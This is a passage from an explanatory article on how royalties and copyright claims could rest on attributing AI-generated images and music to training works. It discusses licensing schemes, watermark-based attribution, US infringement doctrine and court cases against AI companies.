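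It may therefore be fair to pay for the common part as a contribution to the model rather than to a particular song. A separate training payment, like the one in STIM's licence, could cover this. The experiments did not include diffusion models, but the 2024 unlearning method for images ranked many of the same works highly for different pictures, so basing payments on it would create a similar problem.

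### Rougher and simpler ways to pay

The law firm Venable (2026) notes that music royalties already depend on samples, proxies and negotiated rules. Influence scores may therefore not need to be exact if enough people trust them. But a sample of radio broadcasts estimates how often stations played a song, which everyone can define. Influence has several definitions, which produce different rankings of the same works, so the parties have to agree on a definition before they can discuss how much error to accept.

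Other schemes avoid having to measure influence. According to Musicologize, ElevenLabs shares revenue with the artists whose catalogues train its model, and Udio has a feature that credits the artist a user chooses to cover. The musician and researcher Mat Dryhurst said in Water & Music's *The music AI attribution problem* that revenue from a model trained on ten producers can be split ten ways, but he dismissed the idea for a billion-parameter model.

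Bria, which trains image generators on licensed pictures, says it pays contributors according to their influence on outputs. A simpler scheme could pay the harbour painter whenever a user types her name. The service could count these requests exactly, and an auditor could check the count. She would get nothing when her style appears in response to a prompt that doesn't name her, but nobody would have to estimate how often that happens.

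### Marking works before training

ProMark, a method that Asnani, Collomosse and colleagues published in 2024, uses watermarks to attribute generated pictures to groups of training pictures. Before training, the developer adds an invisible watermark to the training pictures, with a different mark for each artist, style or other group. The generator learns to reproduce the right mark in its outputs, and a decoder reads the mark from a finished picture. The method allows up to 65,536 different marks.

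Reading a mark is much easier than searching millions of training images or retraining a model. But the developer has to plan for the mark, so the method can't trace pictures from existing generators. A mark also shows which group the model associates with a picture, not that group's counterfactual influence on it.

Later processing can also damage a watermark. Sony AI reports that none of the audio watermarks its researchers tested survived one neural compression program. Image watermarks may be more or less durable, but anyone running a payment scheme would need to test them before treating a missing mark as proof that an artist was owed nothing.

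### What US copyright law asks

STIM argues that AI-generated music retains the influence of the original works, so rightsholders should receive money in proportion to their contribution. A company can agree by contract to pay on that basis. But US copyright law protects particular expression and generally leaves ideas and styles free to use. The harbour painter's low grey light and ochre band would probably count as style, while the detailed composition of one canvas could be protected expression.

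To win an infringement claim over an output, an artist would have to prove two things. The first is copying in fact, meaning the similarity comes from the artist's work and not from coincidence or a common source. Without direct evidence, courts infer this from access (a reasonable opportunity to see the work) combined with similarities that suggest copying. The second is substantial similarity, meaning the output takes enough of the artist's protected expression. Geddes (2026) stresses in *The New Art Forgers* that copying in fact isn't enough on its own.

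An influence score could at most help with the first of these. *ARIA* (2026), a paper on attribution in music, argues that a single score can't support legal evidence because courts separate ideas from expression. Separate scores for style and subject, which Li and colleagues produced for images, would help a little. But if they showed that the harbour painter had influenced only a picture's style, that finding might earn her money under a licence and weaken her case in court. ArtSavant is similarly limited because it measures recognisable style, not protected expression.

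### The argument from an unchanged output

Attribution decay has suggested a defence for AI companies. Dai told Yavuz that a company could remove a copyrighted image, show that the output stayed the same, and use this as an argument against infringement. In terms of access, the argument would be:

1. An output infringes a work only if the model copied from that work.
2. A model can't copy from a work to which it had no access.
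3. A model trained without the work had no access to it, yet it produces the same output.
4. So the original model did not copy from the work.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the third step is about a different model from the one that made the disputed picture, which did train on the work. Access concerns whether the work was available to be copied, and training records can show whether it was, regardless of how the output changes when the work is removed from the training set.

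Suppose a student has two identical copies of an old essay and copies from the first. Without the first copy, the student would have copied from the second and handed in the same words. This is the preemption problem again. The student still had access to the first copy and did not write the essay independently.

A company could make a better argument by conceding that it had access to the work and claiming that the resemblance is a coincidence. If a model trained without the harbour painter's work makes the same picture, something else can explain the resemblance. This argument has some force, but its strength depends on what the company removed. If posters of her canvases stayed in the training data, the second model may have copied from those, and US law treats copying from a copy as copying. The same applies to the indirect traces in Yavuz's *A Bigger Splash* example. If the company also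 removed all such reproductions and the model still made the same picture, that would be strong evidence against copying.

The defence would also be weakest for near-copies, the outputs most likely to change when the original and its reproductions are removed from the training data. Companies need it less for outputs that share only an artist's style, because those seldom infringe anyway. Gifford told MIT that companies need to revise their current models before they can show that their outputs aren't derivative of individual works.

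Liability for training is separate from liability for outputs. Developers normally copy works to train on them, and a court can decide whether that copying was lawful without considering any output. Yavuz makes this point, and quotes Dai's remark that it is "sort of ironic" that more infringement in training would make the outputs less infringing. If courts accepted as a complete defence that an output cannot be attributed to particular works, developers would have a reason to copy even more.

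James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, told MIT that working attribution would show whether a similarity came from copying or coincidence. He thinks the study gives reason to expect attribution to fail for the models that matter, which would leave courts to assess copying in other ways, some of which they already have. For example, training records can prove access, and an output that repeats a work's odd details, such as a misspelt boat name, is hard to explain as coincidence.

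### What claimants have tried to prove

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists argued that all of Stable Diffusion's outputs were derivative works because the training images were copied wholesale. Techdirt's *The AI Copyright Hype* (2024) reports that the court dismissed this theory, finding it implausible that every output relied on copyrighted images. In August 2024, the judge let revised claims go ahead, including the claim that the model itself contains copies. Extraction experiments can provide direct evidence on that claim, to which a ranking of influence would add little.

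Disney and Universal, which sued Midjourney in 2025, can rely on resemblance to make their case in a way that an artist with a recognisable style but no famous characters can't. Their complaint shows outputs next to characters such as Darth Vader. Copyright can protect a distinctive character, and it would be hard to argue that a recognisable Darth Vader arose by coincidence.

In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a British case, Getty dropped its copyright claims about training and outputs during the trial. In November 2025, the High Court ruled that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy, because it did not store Getty's pictures. Getty won only a limited trade mark claim over outputs that carried versions of its watermark. The same month, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI because its models had memorised song lyrics. In both cases, evidence of specific copied material mattered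 more than evidence of general influence.

### Market dilution

Under the market dilution theory of harm, a claimant doesn't have to trace any output to a particular work. As Geddes describes, the US Copyright Office suggested in May 2025 that AI outputs can dilute the market for works like those in the training data, including by being similar in style, even if no output is substantially similar to any of those works. A month later, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, a case about books, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that outputs could harm authors' sales if they were "similar enough" in subject matter or genre to compete.

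Geddes warns that this replaces substantial similarity with "substitutive similarity", and could eventually restrict human artists who work in existing styles. That could happen if courts apply the idea to individual outputs. But Chhabria was discussing whether Meta's copying for training was fair use, and an artist who has never copied anyone's work doesn't need that defence.

To prove dilution, a claimant has to show that generated works compete with hers and reduce her sales, which requires market data instead of attribution scores. Chhabria ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had offered no meaningful evidence of dilution.

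Attribution decay does not necessarily defeat the theory, even though a generator could flood the market with harbour scenes without the harbour painter's 200 canvases. US courts assess market harm by asking what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, a test the Supreme Court set out in *Campbell v. Acuff-Rose* in 1994. This test is closer to group removal than to leave-one-out, because it directs attention to what the generator could sell if its developer had copied none of the painters in that market.

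### A right to credit

Geddes would rather strengthen artists' right to credit than make infringement easier to prove. Geddes distinguishes misattribution, where someone falsely presents AI-generated art as an artist's own, from non-attribution, where nobody acknowledges the human work behind it. In 2023, for example, the illustrator Tomer Hanuka found 400 generated images in his style on sale under his name. Proving that kind of misattribution requires the sales listing but doesn't require measuring influence.

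To address non-attribution, Geddes suggests that Congress could require outputs to carry metadata disclosing the copyrighted training data. A list of all that data would need no influence scores, but it might contain millions of names, and few buyers would find the harbour painter among them. A short list of the most influential works for each picture would be more useful, but somebody would have to choose an attribution method, and different methods would produce mostly different lists. When a prompt names an artist, the metadata could simply record the name.

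In *AI Artists and Anti Moral Rights*, Bambauer and Woods (2026) argue that bills to give artists control over attribution are almost certain to fail because US intellectual property law is deeply hostile to such rights. They advise reformers to make financial arguments and use trademark law. Trademark claims usually depend on whether buyers are likely to be confused about who made or endorsed something. The harbour painter could test for such confusion by showing the pictures to buyers, without access to the model or its training data.
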